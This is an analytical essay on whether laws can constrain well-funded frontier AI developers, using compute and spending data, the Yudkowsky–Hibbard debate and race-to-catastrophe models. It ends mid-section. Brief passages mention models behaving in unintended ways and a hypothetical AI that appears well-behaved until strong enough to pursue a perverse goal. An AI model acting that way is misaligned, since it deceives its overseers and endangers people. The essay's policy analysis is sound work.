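# Can regulation constrain well-funded frontier AI developers, and does the team matter more than its resources?

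## What a frontier developer needs, and what a law can ask of it

A frontier developer is an organization that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI are five frontier developers with very large numbers of chips. Smaller companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, are some way behind. Some statutes instead define frontier developers by the amount of computation used to train a model.

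Regulating frontier AI developers raises two questions. The first is whether law can slow or stop a rich laboratory that would build advanced AI even if nobody had done the safety work. The second is whether a developer's skill and understanding do more than its money and computing power to determine what it builds and how safely.

Whether regulation can constrain well-funded frontier developers depends partly on whether the team matters more than its resources. Governments find it easiest to act on things they can count. Fines take money and export bans withhold chips, but such rules work only if the developer cannot do without that money or those chips. If a team with better ideas could reach the same result on a tenth of the hardware, a chip rule would hold back only less able developers. If hardware is what matters, a government can limit what a laboratory builds without judging its team's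 competence.

### What a frontier laboratory consists of

Chips are the easiest part to count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, measures each fleet in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.2 million). Those chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. SpaceXAI, probably the smallest of the five, had about 615,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a few others, so a rule on those suppliers would also reach OpenAI and Anthropic.

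Renting on that scale takes capital. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's share prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its actual spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, a $1 million fine equals about 15 minutes of that spending.

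A frontier developer also needs people. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. That figure includes sales staff and lawyers, so the number who could design a frontier training run is surely much lower. Mint reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase that September. Chips therefore now do some of the work that would once have required a bigger team, which makes team and equipment harder to separate.

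Unpublished methods, such as training recipes, data mixtures and the knowledge of which experiments failed, are harder to quantify. Laboratories usually guard even their measurements of training progress as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains, and OpenAI made news when it published some in November 2026. The closest available figure is a best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better methods and data together cut the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. That estimate covers both published and secret improvements.

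Training data used to be text from the web, which was close to free. Developers now filter that text heavily, generate synthetic text, and buy tasks that models can practice on by trial and error. Epoch AI puts the data-related costs of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars.

### Compute, experiments and methods

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A summary by Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The summary is undated and puts growth in frontier training compute at about fivefold a year, so larger runs have probably happened since. An H100 GPU performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If all of OpenAI's chips in late 2025 had run at 35% of their peak speed and done nothing else, they could have repeated the Grok 4 run in about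 ten days.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which a legal duty applies. Legislators like thresholds because a developer knows before training starts whether it will cross one. But the final training run uses only a small part of a laboratory's computing power. Most of the rest is experimental compute, which is spent on research trials.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided that spending between final training runs and other R&D. They took research spending from stock-exchange filings (for OpenAI, from an earlier estimate) and estimated each final run's cost from its FLOP, chip speed and hourly chip rent.

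| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder also includes synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap in operations is probably narrower. Even so, a threshold that counts only the final run misses most research spending, which keeps growing. At least 66% of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

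Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Most writers also count better data as algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the gain and that the name is misleading. Suppose a law imposes duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and a model just above that threshold is dangerous enough to justify them. If the compute needed for that capability falls tenfold a year, another developer can build an equally capable model a year later with 10^25 FLOP, without those duties.

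How quickly this happens in practice is uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, which would put the equally capable model between 5×10^25 and 2×10^24 FLOP, below the threshold in either case. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold, but its results for three families of models range from fiftyfold to no improvement. In one clean example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison works out to a two- to fivefold improvement a year.

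None of this shows whether the progress belongs to particular developers or is shared by all of them. New methods give no team an advantage if everyone learns them at once. The closest measurable thing to a better team is developer-specific efficiency, which is how much more performance one developer gets than others from the same compute at the same date. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT find that this advantage exists, and that it shows up more in small, cheap models than at the frontier.

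An advantage of this kind spreads as researchers change jobs and rivals study one another's models and papers. Rivals can also use distillation, which transfers part of a stronger model's ability at lower cost by training another model on its outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Copying has limits, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that rich laboratories also copy poor ones, and that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. They would presumably not run those experiments if they could copy everything they needed.

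Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as compute. At an elasticity of 1, a 10% rise in the price of compute relative to researchers leads a developer to use about 10% less compute per researcher. When the elasticity is near zero, the developer can hardly adjust, and researchers without chips are of little use. In the production function that economists normally use for this, an elasticity below 1 means that the supply of chips sets a ceiling on output, which extra researchers cannot raise. A rule restricting chips therefore looks stronger the lower the elasticity is.

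### Building skill and safety skill

"The team decides the outcome" can refer to two kinds of skill, which imply different policies. Building skill is a team's ability to make more capable AI from given resources. Safety skill is its ability to understand its systems, foresee failures and prevent them.

People who are good at training models are probably also better, to some extent, at noticing when training goes wrong, but they can't always foresee what a model will be able to do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the essay in which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released the training measurements, describes this gap. OpenAI tracks how well each model predicts the next fragment of text, measured as log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. Models below 0.8 had major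 new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that those abilities would arrive at those scores. The team had the very high level of skill needed to lower the score, but didn't know what abilities would result. Mint reports that Anthropic's prospectus opens its 88 risk factors with a similar admission that its models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again. Prospectuses routinely list risks that may never occur, but this one refers to behavior that has already happened.

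Regulation should depend on whether the decisive skill is building models or making them safe. If building skill is decisive, rationing chips does less to hold back an able team, which may also reach dangerous capabilities sooner. It matters a great deal which developer reaches them if safety skill is decisive, and a rule that treats all large developers alike ignores differences in that skill. Both could be true at once. The bad case is a laboratory that is good at building models but poor at making them safe, which a regulator couldn't identify from its funding or chip count.

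### Four grades of constraint

Constraining a developer means changing what it does. That change can be small or very large, so the question of whether regulation can constrain a rich laboratory is four questions in one.

The mildest requirement a law can impose is disclosure. The developer still builds what it would have built anyway, but it must tell a regulator or the public what it is building, what its tests found or what went wrong. Disclosure costs very little compared with what the developer spends on compute, and it protects people only if somebody acts on the information.

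A law can go further by requiring the developer to take precautions, such as testing a model before release or protecting it from theft. The developer continues its work but diverts some money and staff to safety. The benefit depends on someone knowing which precautions are effective.

Slowing a developer means it reaches a given capability later than it otherwise would. According to Hindustan Times, Pachocki has proposed a version of this for the industry, in which laboratories would cross a limit on measured progress only after meeting a concrete safety milestone. His limit is based on results rather than compute. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gave a reason to prefer this: much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently, which a cap on compute alone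 would miss.

A rule that stops a developer keeps it from building the system at all. If the rule binds one company while its rivals carry on, it may mainly affect who builds the system first.

Governments have five main legal instruments for producing these effects:

- Disclosure duties oblige a developer to publish or report specified facts, such as its safety policy or a serious incident. They can correct false impressions and give other authorities something to work with. They do not in themselves forbid anything.
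- Liability makes a developer pay for harm after the event, usually through the courts. The prospect of paying is supposed to buy precautions in advance. That works less well if the company can easily afford the damages, or if the harm is so large that no company could pay.
- Licensing forbids an activity until an authority has approved it, as with nuclear power stations and new medicines. The developer has to make the case for safety, and the authority can delay or refuse. It needs officials with enough safety skill of their own to judge the application.
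- An input control restricts what AI is made from, chiefly advanced chips, and not the developer's conduct. It can slow a laboratory that has no intention of cooperating, and it requires no view about how careful the laboratory is. Algorithmic progress and distillation wear it down over time.
- Prohibition bans a type of system, or training beyond a certain size, outright. It is the simplest rule to state. Enforcing it means detecting violations by exactly the companies with the most reason to hide them.

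What a rule demands on paper also depends on its details, above all where the threshold sits and how large the penalty is.

### What the evidence can show

Arguments and economic models can show what would follow if, for instance, researchers could not replace chips, but they cannot establish whether that premise is true. Analysts try to test such premises with statistical studies of large numbers of released models, but they have to estimate much of the training compute, and their conclusions can depend on a single assumption. In Epoch AI's essay, the author concedes that one of his own papers is an example. It treated every laboratory's software as equally good at any given date. The critic Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower.

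Comparing individual laboratories is a more direct way to study the effect of the team. But there are very few of them, and money and talent attract each other, so when a laboratory with plenty of both succeeds, it is hard to tell which one was responsible. Natural experiments, such as an export control that cuts off one group's chips, help somewhat.

Only enforcement shows whether a statute has changed what a company does, and enforcement against frontier developers is still very new. Other industries have decades of experience with rich firms and determined regulators, but it is hard to judge how far a bank or a drug company resembles an AI laboratory. Developers' own pauses and safety failures show what they do when no law compels them, although outsiders often have to rely on the company's account of what happened.

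## Arguments and models: why law might fail and why the team might decide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), and Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin debated both questions between 2001 and 2006, long before frontier developers existed. They argued mostly by email. Yudkowsky trusted the most capable researchers and Hibbard elected government. They had almost no evidence, but some of their premises can now be checked.

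### The ablest team or the richest owner

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described how to build "Friendly AI", meaning AI that helps people and doesn't harm them, even once it is far more intelligent than they are. He also considered whether governments should require it, and decided that they should not. His argument has four premises:

1. The most advanced projects will have the brightest researchers.
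2. The brightest researchers are the people most likely to solve the safety problems.
3. A legislature or committee will understand less than those researchers do. It will enforce whatever sounds plausible, such as unbreakable commands in the style of Isaac Asimov's robot stories.
4. Nobody can write a law that a court could objectively verify and that would also guarantee a safe AI.

He therefore expected any rules Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". He compared them to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code divided into self-contained parts. A programmer who doesn't grasp the idea will obey by writing code that only looks modular.

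Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, started from who would own the machines:

1. The most powerful AIs will run on the largest computers, which belong to wealthy organizations.
2. Individual researchers may have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organizations will read, hire or buy their way to them, and governments may simply seize them.
3. The organization will choose what its AI pursues. For a company that means profit, and for a government it means political and military power.
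4. Only government regulation, with a strong public movement behind it, can make these organizations protect everyone else.

Hibbard's first premise has held up well. He contrasted a researcher's $5,000 desktop with a $5 billion computer, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this in the 2001 book. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line far above human ability that falls slowly as computers improve, with AI arriving when the line reaches the most capable project. He thought more computing power would not make safety easier in the same way, because safety depends on design and depth of understanding. His first two premises therefore weaken as computing power grows. A project can eventually succeed with less talent, and its talent may be enough to build AI but not to make it safe.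 He wrote that if researchers' ability turned out to matter little compared with funding, safety would depend on how widely a workable theory of safety had spread among AI researchers.

That concession matters more than the argument it qualifies, because it makes the case against regulation depend on the effect of talent relative to money, an empirical quantity that Yudkowsky listed as one of five relevant factors.

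His third premise is also conditional. A review board does some good if at least one leading project is less competent than the board, even if the board understands safety no better than the average researcher. That benefit must then outweigh the trouble the board causes everyone else, and Yudkowsky guessed that it would not. With five very large developers and a group of followers, it is no longer far-fetched that one of them is worse at safety than a well-staffed regulator.

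The fourth premise is the strongest, though it rules out less than he supposed. It counts against any law meant to guarantee a safe AI, but rules that require developers to publish test results or report a theft, or that delay a training run, aren't meant to guarantee that.

Hibbard's weak point is his third premise. In an email with the subject line *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) replied that few people want to destroy the world and that the real danger is somebody doing it by accident. An organization that tries to give its AI selfish goals will also fail, because the AI won't do what its makers thought they had told it to do. On this view, a law about whose values go into the machine addresses the wrong problem.

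But in the same email, Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people with enough computing power might "brute-force" AI without understanding it. He added that safety cannot be brute-forced. He didn't say so in 2003, but his argument implies that the worst case is a rich developer with little safety skill, and that limiting its computing power would reduce the danger even if nobody in government could judge its designs.

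### Naming one regulation

On 26 May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the odds of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said that every advocate of regulation had so far failed this challenge.

Hibbard (2003) answered three days later under the same subject line. He proposed that any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations a second be required to have human happiness as its only initial goal. Experts in human behavior would train the machine to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. He guessed that N should be about 10^15, with case-by-case exemptions for harmless uses.

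Most of the email is about enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. There are few chip factories, so the state could require every powerful chip to detect when it is in a large cluster and stop working unless the cluster has an inspection certificate. It could also restrict the most powerful chips to inspected data centers. Police would recruit informers, since a project of that size needs many people and some will talk. Treaties would extend the system abroad, with inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the looser version, private projects could get licenses, but inspectors would be placed in their design teams and the designers would have to prove that they were following the rules.

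Yudkowsky attacked the goal. Hibbard's next email (2003) quotes him as saying that an AI that wanted to see happy faces could satisfy itself with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". It would appear to behave well until it was strong enough to replace people with them. The objection is serious and supports Yudkowsky's third premise, because an intelligent advocate of regulation had tried to write a safe rule and produced one that could be fatal. In another email of 29 May (2003), Yudkowsky added that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

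The objection does not affect the enforcement half of the plan, because licenses, chip controls and resident inspectors would work just as well with a different requirement or a simple ban. Their weakness is the threshold, since Hibbard's limit for an entire machine is about the peak speed of a single H100. He anticipated this kind of problem and listed events that would defeat the plan, including a program that reached human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second. Algorithmic progress causes the same problem gradually, by reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

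Yudkowsky's alternative had its own problem, which was enforcement. In a 2006 question for Yudkowsky ahead of a conference, Hibbard asked how anyone would enforce a friendly design without government, and whether the Singularity Institute intended to build AI before everybody else and take over the world before governments could react. A safe design protects people only if every dangerous project adopts it or the safe project wins, and even the most capable team has no obvious way to guarantee either.

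### Resources as one requirement of six

By 2017 Yudkowsky no longer thought that the leading projects could handle the problem. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, an essay he wrote in 2017 and released five years later, listed what a project would need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a human at most tasks) without disaster:

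- The people with legal and practical control understand how dangerous the work is.
- The project can keep its discoveries secret.
- Its security is good enough that a major government can't quietly steal the code.
- Its leaders and staff have a credible commitment to the common good.
- Somebody with real technical authority can invent new, deep safety measures, and everyone expects the work to be extremely hard. He called this "alignment mindset", alignment being the task of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend.
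- It has enough computing power, talent and private knowledge to compete at the frontier.

Resources matter because they give a team time. Yudkowsky expected that, for at least a year, a team would have a system it could not yet use safely, but which anyone could make catastrophic by removing the safeguards and running it at full power. A project needs a lead long enough to get through that period. He thought two years would be an adequate lead and that DeepMind was the most likely to get one.

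The fifth requirement, alignment mindset, is harder to buy, because people without it can't tell who has it. A rich organization that enters the field will by default hire the wrong people and not notice. In his judgment, neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had made a real start on it. This contradicts the second premise of 2001, because the most advanced projects had brilliant researchers who, by his standard, still lacked safety skill. But his standard is hard to apply from outside, and he named himself, Nate Soares and possibly Paul Christiano as the people who could meet it, which is a reason for some caution about his verdict.

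The essay also implies a problem for disclosure laws. If safety depends on keeping methods secret, a law that makes a developer publish too much could help a less careful developer. Legislators can partly avoid this by requiring developers to disclose incidents and test results but not training methods.

In 2001 Yudkowsky saw no way for the world to give up AI, and suggested that anyone who disagreed should first get every country to give up nuclear weapons. But in a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Under his proposal, governments would track sales of AI chips and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

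Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger gave one reason for the change in the comments under *Six Dimensions*, where he wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their alignment research had failed. A halt also avoids the old argument about courts, because an inspector can count chips without understanding what a safe AI looks like. The halt is essentially Hibbard's enforcement plan without the happiness rule. Yudkowsky's other objection in 2001 was about countries and groups that refuse to join. In 2023 he answered that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at the risk of war with a country outside the agreement. Other writers based their case against regulation mainly on such holdouts.

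### Rules that help whoever evades them

McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* that if the United States gave up AI, rogue states would have more reason to develop it. He thought a treaty would fail because inspectors couldn't verify compliance. A nuclear bomb needs heavy infrastructure, whereas AI research "can be done in a garage", or at least by institutions no richer than colleges. He also expected a domestic ban to be hard to enforce. He proposed that government fund safe AI instead, with expert panels choosing projects as they do for medical research at the National Institutes of Health. He accepted that officials did not know enough to write the requirements themselves.

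Kaushal and Nolan, in Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence* (2015), applied the problem to a single country. They argued that compliance slows teams that obey the law. If the law is easy to evade, teams that ignore it gain a net advantage, which makes the first very powerful AI more likely to come from a team willing to break safety rules.

That logic is sound, but its conclusion depends on how much compliance costs compared with evasion. For the most capable systems, evasion has become extremely expensive. An outlaw who wanted to match OpenAI's fleet would need well over a million advanced chips and the power to run them, which is more than any garage could hold or any college could pay for.

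A developer in a garage may eventually be able to match today's frontier models, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Suppose the compute needed to match Grok 4 falls tenfold a year from the original 5×10^26 FLOP, in line with Epoch AI's best guess. After four years, 100 H100s running at 35% of peak speed could match it in about 17 days. If the compute needed only halves each year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the same chips would need about 28 years. So a rule that binds only large companies can work for a while at the frontier, but nobody can say with confidence how long it will keep a particular capability out of reach of small groups.

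*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the case against regulation's ability to constrain frontier AI developers. Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, medicine or policing. He doubts that they can control the development of more capable models, for three reasons.

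Koonin's first reason is that compliance is hard to verify. Uranium enrichment needs big plants and rare materials, so the IAEA has something to inspect. Even biological weapons leave traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. He argues that AI training looks like any other computing from outside. The finished model is a file that anyone can copy in seconds.

His second argument is that states act in their own interest. They keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice, and limiting AI would mean giving up military power as well as income. Democracies would comply in public view, while closed states could choose whether to comply.

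His third point is that AI is useful. Most countries can give up nuclear weapons without their citizens noticing much loss. Restraint on AI means slower drug discovery and worse diagnostics, so doctors, farmers and software developers would all lobby against it.

Koonin also responds to people who want to supervise AI laboratories the way examiners supervise banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which it can't get anywhere else, but an AI laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread out its operations or release its models openly.

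The usual reply is that expensive training leaves few enough firms for a regulator to watch. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short summary of this debate, credits Scherer (2015) with an early version of the argument, that AI may be open to regulation precisely because large corporations and governments are doing more of the work. These companies have a lot to lose from breaking the law, although how much depends on the odds of detection and the size of the penalty. Each also has a reason to report a competitor that cheats.

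This reply is fairly strong against Koonin's first reason. The model in his example has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and is nowhere near the frontier, though training it on a rented cluster may look just like weather forecasting, as he says. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. With 15 trillion fragments, that comes to about 6×10^24 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of Grok 4's total. Data centers drawing more than a gigawatt are much easier to find than such a cluster.

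The laboratories are also less free to leave the country than he suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the companies that rent them chips, and two gigawatts of data centers can't be moved quickly. A laboratory could take a finished model abroad on a disk, but moving the ability to train its successor would take far longer.

The reply is much weaker against Koonin's other two reasons. Having only a few American firms to regulate doesn't help a regulator with China, and it doesn't make voters willing to wait for better medicine. But Koonin grants that nuclear controls slowed the spread of weapons without preventing it, and regulators might want to slow AI too. If he is right, he shows only that one country can't stop AI development everywhere. He himself supports requiring frontier laboratories in the United States to keep records of capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and to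 disclose them in confidence to a designated government body. He would not give that body the power to approve releases in advance.

### A race between teams of different ability

Koonin, McGinnis, and Kaushal and Nolan all assume that a restrained developer loses ground to an unrestrained one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a small mathematical model of this situation. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

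A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, where e is "enmity". Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. With e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the rival's by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the rival, or cut its own safety to just below s − D and win, which is worth about s − D. Cutting safety is better for the rival when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking this, so it chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D is at least e.

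With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. At that level, the rival gets 0.2 whether or not it undercuts the leader on safety, so it has no reason to do so.

The paper has no regulator. The results below come from an extension of its model that adds a legal minimum for safety, and are not from Armstrong and colleagues. The extension uses the same lead and enmity, and assumes that teams obey any rule that applies to them.

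| Legal minimum | Who must obey it | Winner | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Leader | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | Leader only | Rival | Just under 0.4 |
| 0.6 | Both | Leader | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | Both | Leader | 0.5 |

When the law binds only the leader, the rival can win with any safety level below 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Winning with a level just under 0.4 is worth almost 0.4 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the rival cuts its safety and wins the race. The winner changes, but the public faces almost the same risk of disaster as before. This example illustrates Kaushal and Nolan's argument.

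When the law binds both teams, the rival can't set its safety below 0.6. The leader can raise its safety to 0.8 and still match the rival's best legal score, which is enough because the leader wins ties, as in the original model. The leader ends up safer than the law requires because the rival can no longer compete by dropping below 0.6.

The last row follows from the same logic but is less obvious. The leader already exceeds a minimum of 0.3 without any law, yet imposing that minimum on both teams still raises the leader from 0.4 to 0.5, because in this model the rule works by restraining the follower. A law that covers only the largest or most advanced developers would leave out the follower, the team it most needs to cover.

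The leader's safety level also depends on the size of its lead. If a chip restriction hit the leader harder than the follower and cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.2. Restricting the follower's chips enough to widen the lead to 0.3 would raise the leader's safety level to 0.6.

The model can't separate the effect of the team from the effect of its resources, because it combines both into a single measure, capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a later paper that builds on the model, describes capability as the speed a firm can reach with its "talent, money, and other resources" (2021). A lead that comes from better researchers therefore has the same effect as one that comes from more chips. The model also has no variable for skill at safety, so every team gives up the same amount of speed for the same amount of safety.

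The assumption most open to doubt is about how much speed a team gives up for safety. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth of the programming effort of building it, and concluded that reckless projects would have little advantage in speed. If he was right, racing does much less damage and a legal minimum for safety slows an honest team very little. If safety is slow and expensive, Armstrong and colleagues are closer to the truth. A team with great safety skill would lose less speed than others, which is one way a good team could matter even in a hard race.

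Armstrong and colleagues also use their model to calculate the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum μ. With μ = 1, enmity of 1 and open information, the chance is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figure to about 42%. Raising μ to 2, which makes ability count for more relative to cutting corners, has the same effect.

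In many cases, knowing about capabilities increases the risk. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the two-team risk is 50% rather than 67%. This is a problem for laws that require disclosure, but a later model weakens the result. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that revealing capabilities makes teams compete less if they are far apart but may lead them to cut corners if they are close. Whether publishing capability results helps or harms would then depend on how close the race is at the time.

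### Why a larger catastrophe may not slow anyone down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which arriving first brings a large advantage and a disaster harms every player. The players deploy early as though the risk did not exist, however large the possible disaster. A developer that waits gives up the advantage but remains exposed to the disaster its rival may cause. Fear of a shared loss therefore can't replace a law, but a penalty that falls only on the developer who took the risk could still change the decision to deploy early.

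Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model has three identical laboratories in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. Compute doubles every six months. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the danger at every later stage, so going slower usually means reaching each stage with more of it.

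A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, worth half of what the industry stands to gain at the end. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the stakes of all three. Each therefore compares the danger that one more month of delay would remove with what the month would cost it. Gan shows that a racing laboratory accepts the delay only if it cuts the total hazard by at least

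Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the requirement is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that binds everyone, delay costs nobody the prize and the industry counts the whole hazard, so the requirement drops to r, which is 0.25%.

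| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 6% chance of catastrophe in the last row is attractive, but it depends on a rule that lets laboratories use only 0.06% of their compute to make models more capable, which is close to a prohibition. A legislature seems more likely to pass a one-year delay, but that still leaves the chance of catastrophe near 50%.

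Restraint by a single laboratory achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does. If one of the three drops to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. In the two-team example above, binding the leader alone gained nothing. Restraint by one laboratory helps more in Gan's model because its rivals are equally able and partly slow down in response.

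Racing also weakens rules about safety effort. In Gan's model, when every laboratory must spend 25% of its compute on safety, racing laboratories spend the remaining 75% on capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits speed. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord includes safety controls and outside audits but no limit on speed, so in the model it can lower the risk but not slow the race.

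Gan finds one other way to remove the incentive to race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. He notes that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, who are not in the model. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions* recommends almost the opposite, a single careful project that is far ahead and keeps its research tightly closed. The proposals differ because Gan assumes equally competent laboratories that race for the prize, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that nearly every laboratory is incompetent at safety and would misuse whatever it learned.

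None of Gan's percentages are forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research, then chooses κ to produce that share. This choice is part of the reason the commercial prize looks like the main cause of the race. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the other cause, each laboratory's neglect of the harm it does to the rest, closes only 39%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, so coordination still helps, but by less. When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes laboratories choose the 50% share.

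The laboratories in Gan's model also have identical staff, methods and chips. This simplification is reasonable for studying incentives, but it leaves out any difference between teams. A common limit on research shares would slow all the laboratories equally only if they were alike. A laboratory that gets twice as much progress from each chip would still pull ahead under the same limit, and the contest for the prize would start again.

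## Statistical studies: how much compute, shared methods and the developer each explain

In Gan's model, every laboratory gets the same progress from each chip. Mertens and colleagues measured how much real developers differ, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for most of the performance of the best models.

### 809 models and one equation

For each model, the researchers collected a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated training compute from the model's size and the amount of text behind it. They then fitted this equation:

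log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Log-odds stretch the ends of the percentage scale, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1 and 88% has about 2.

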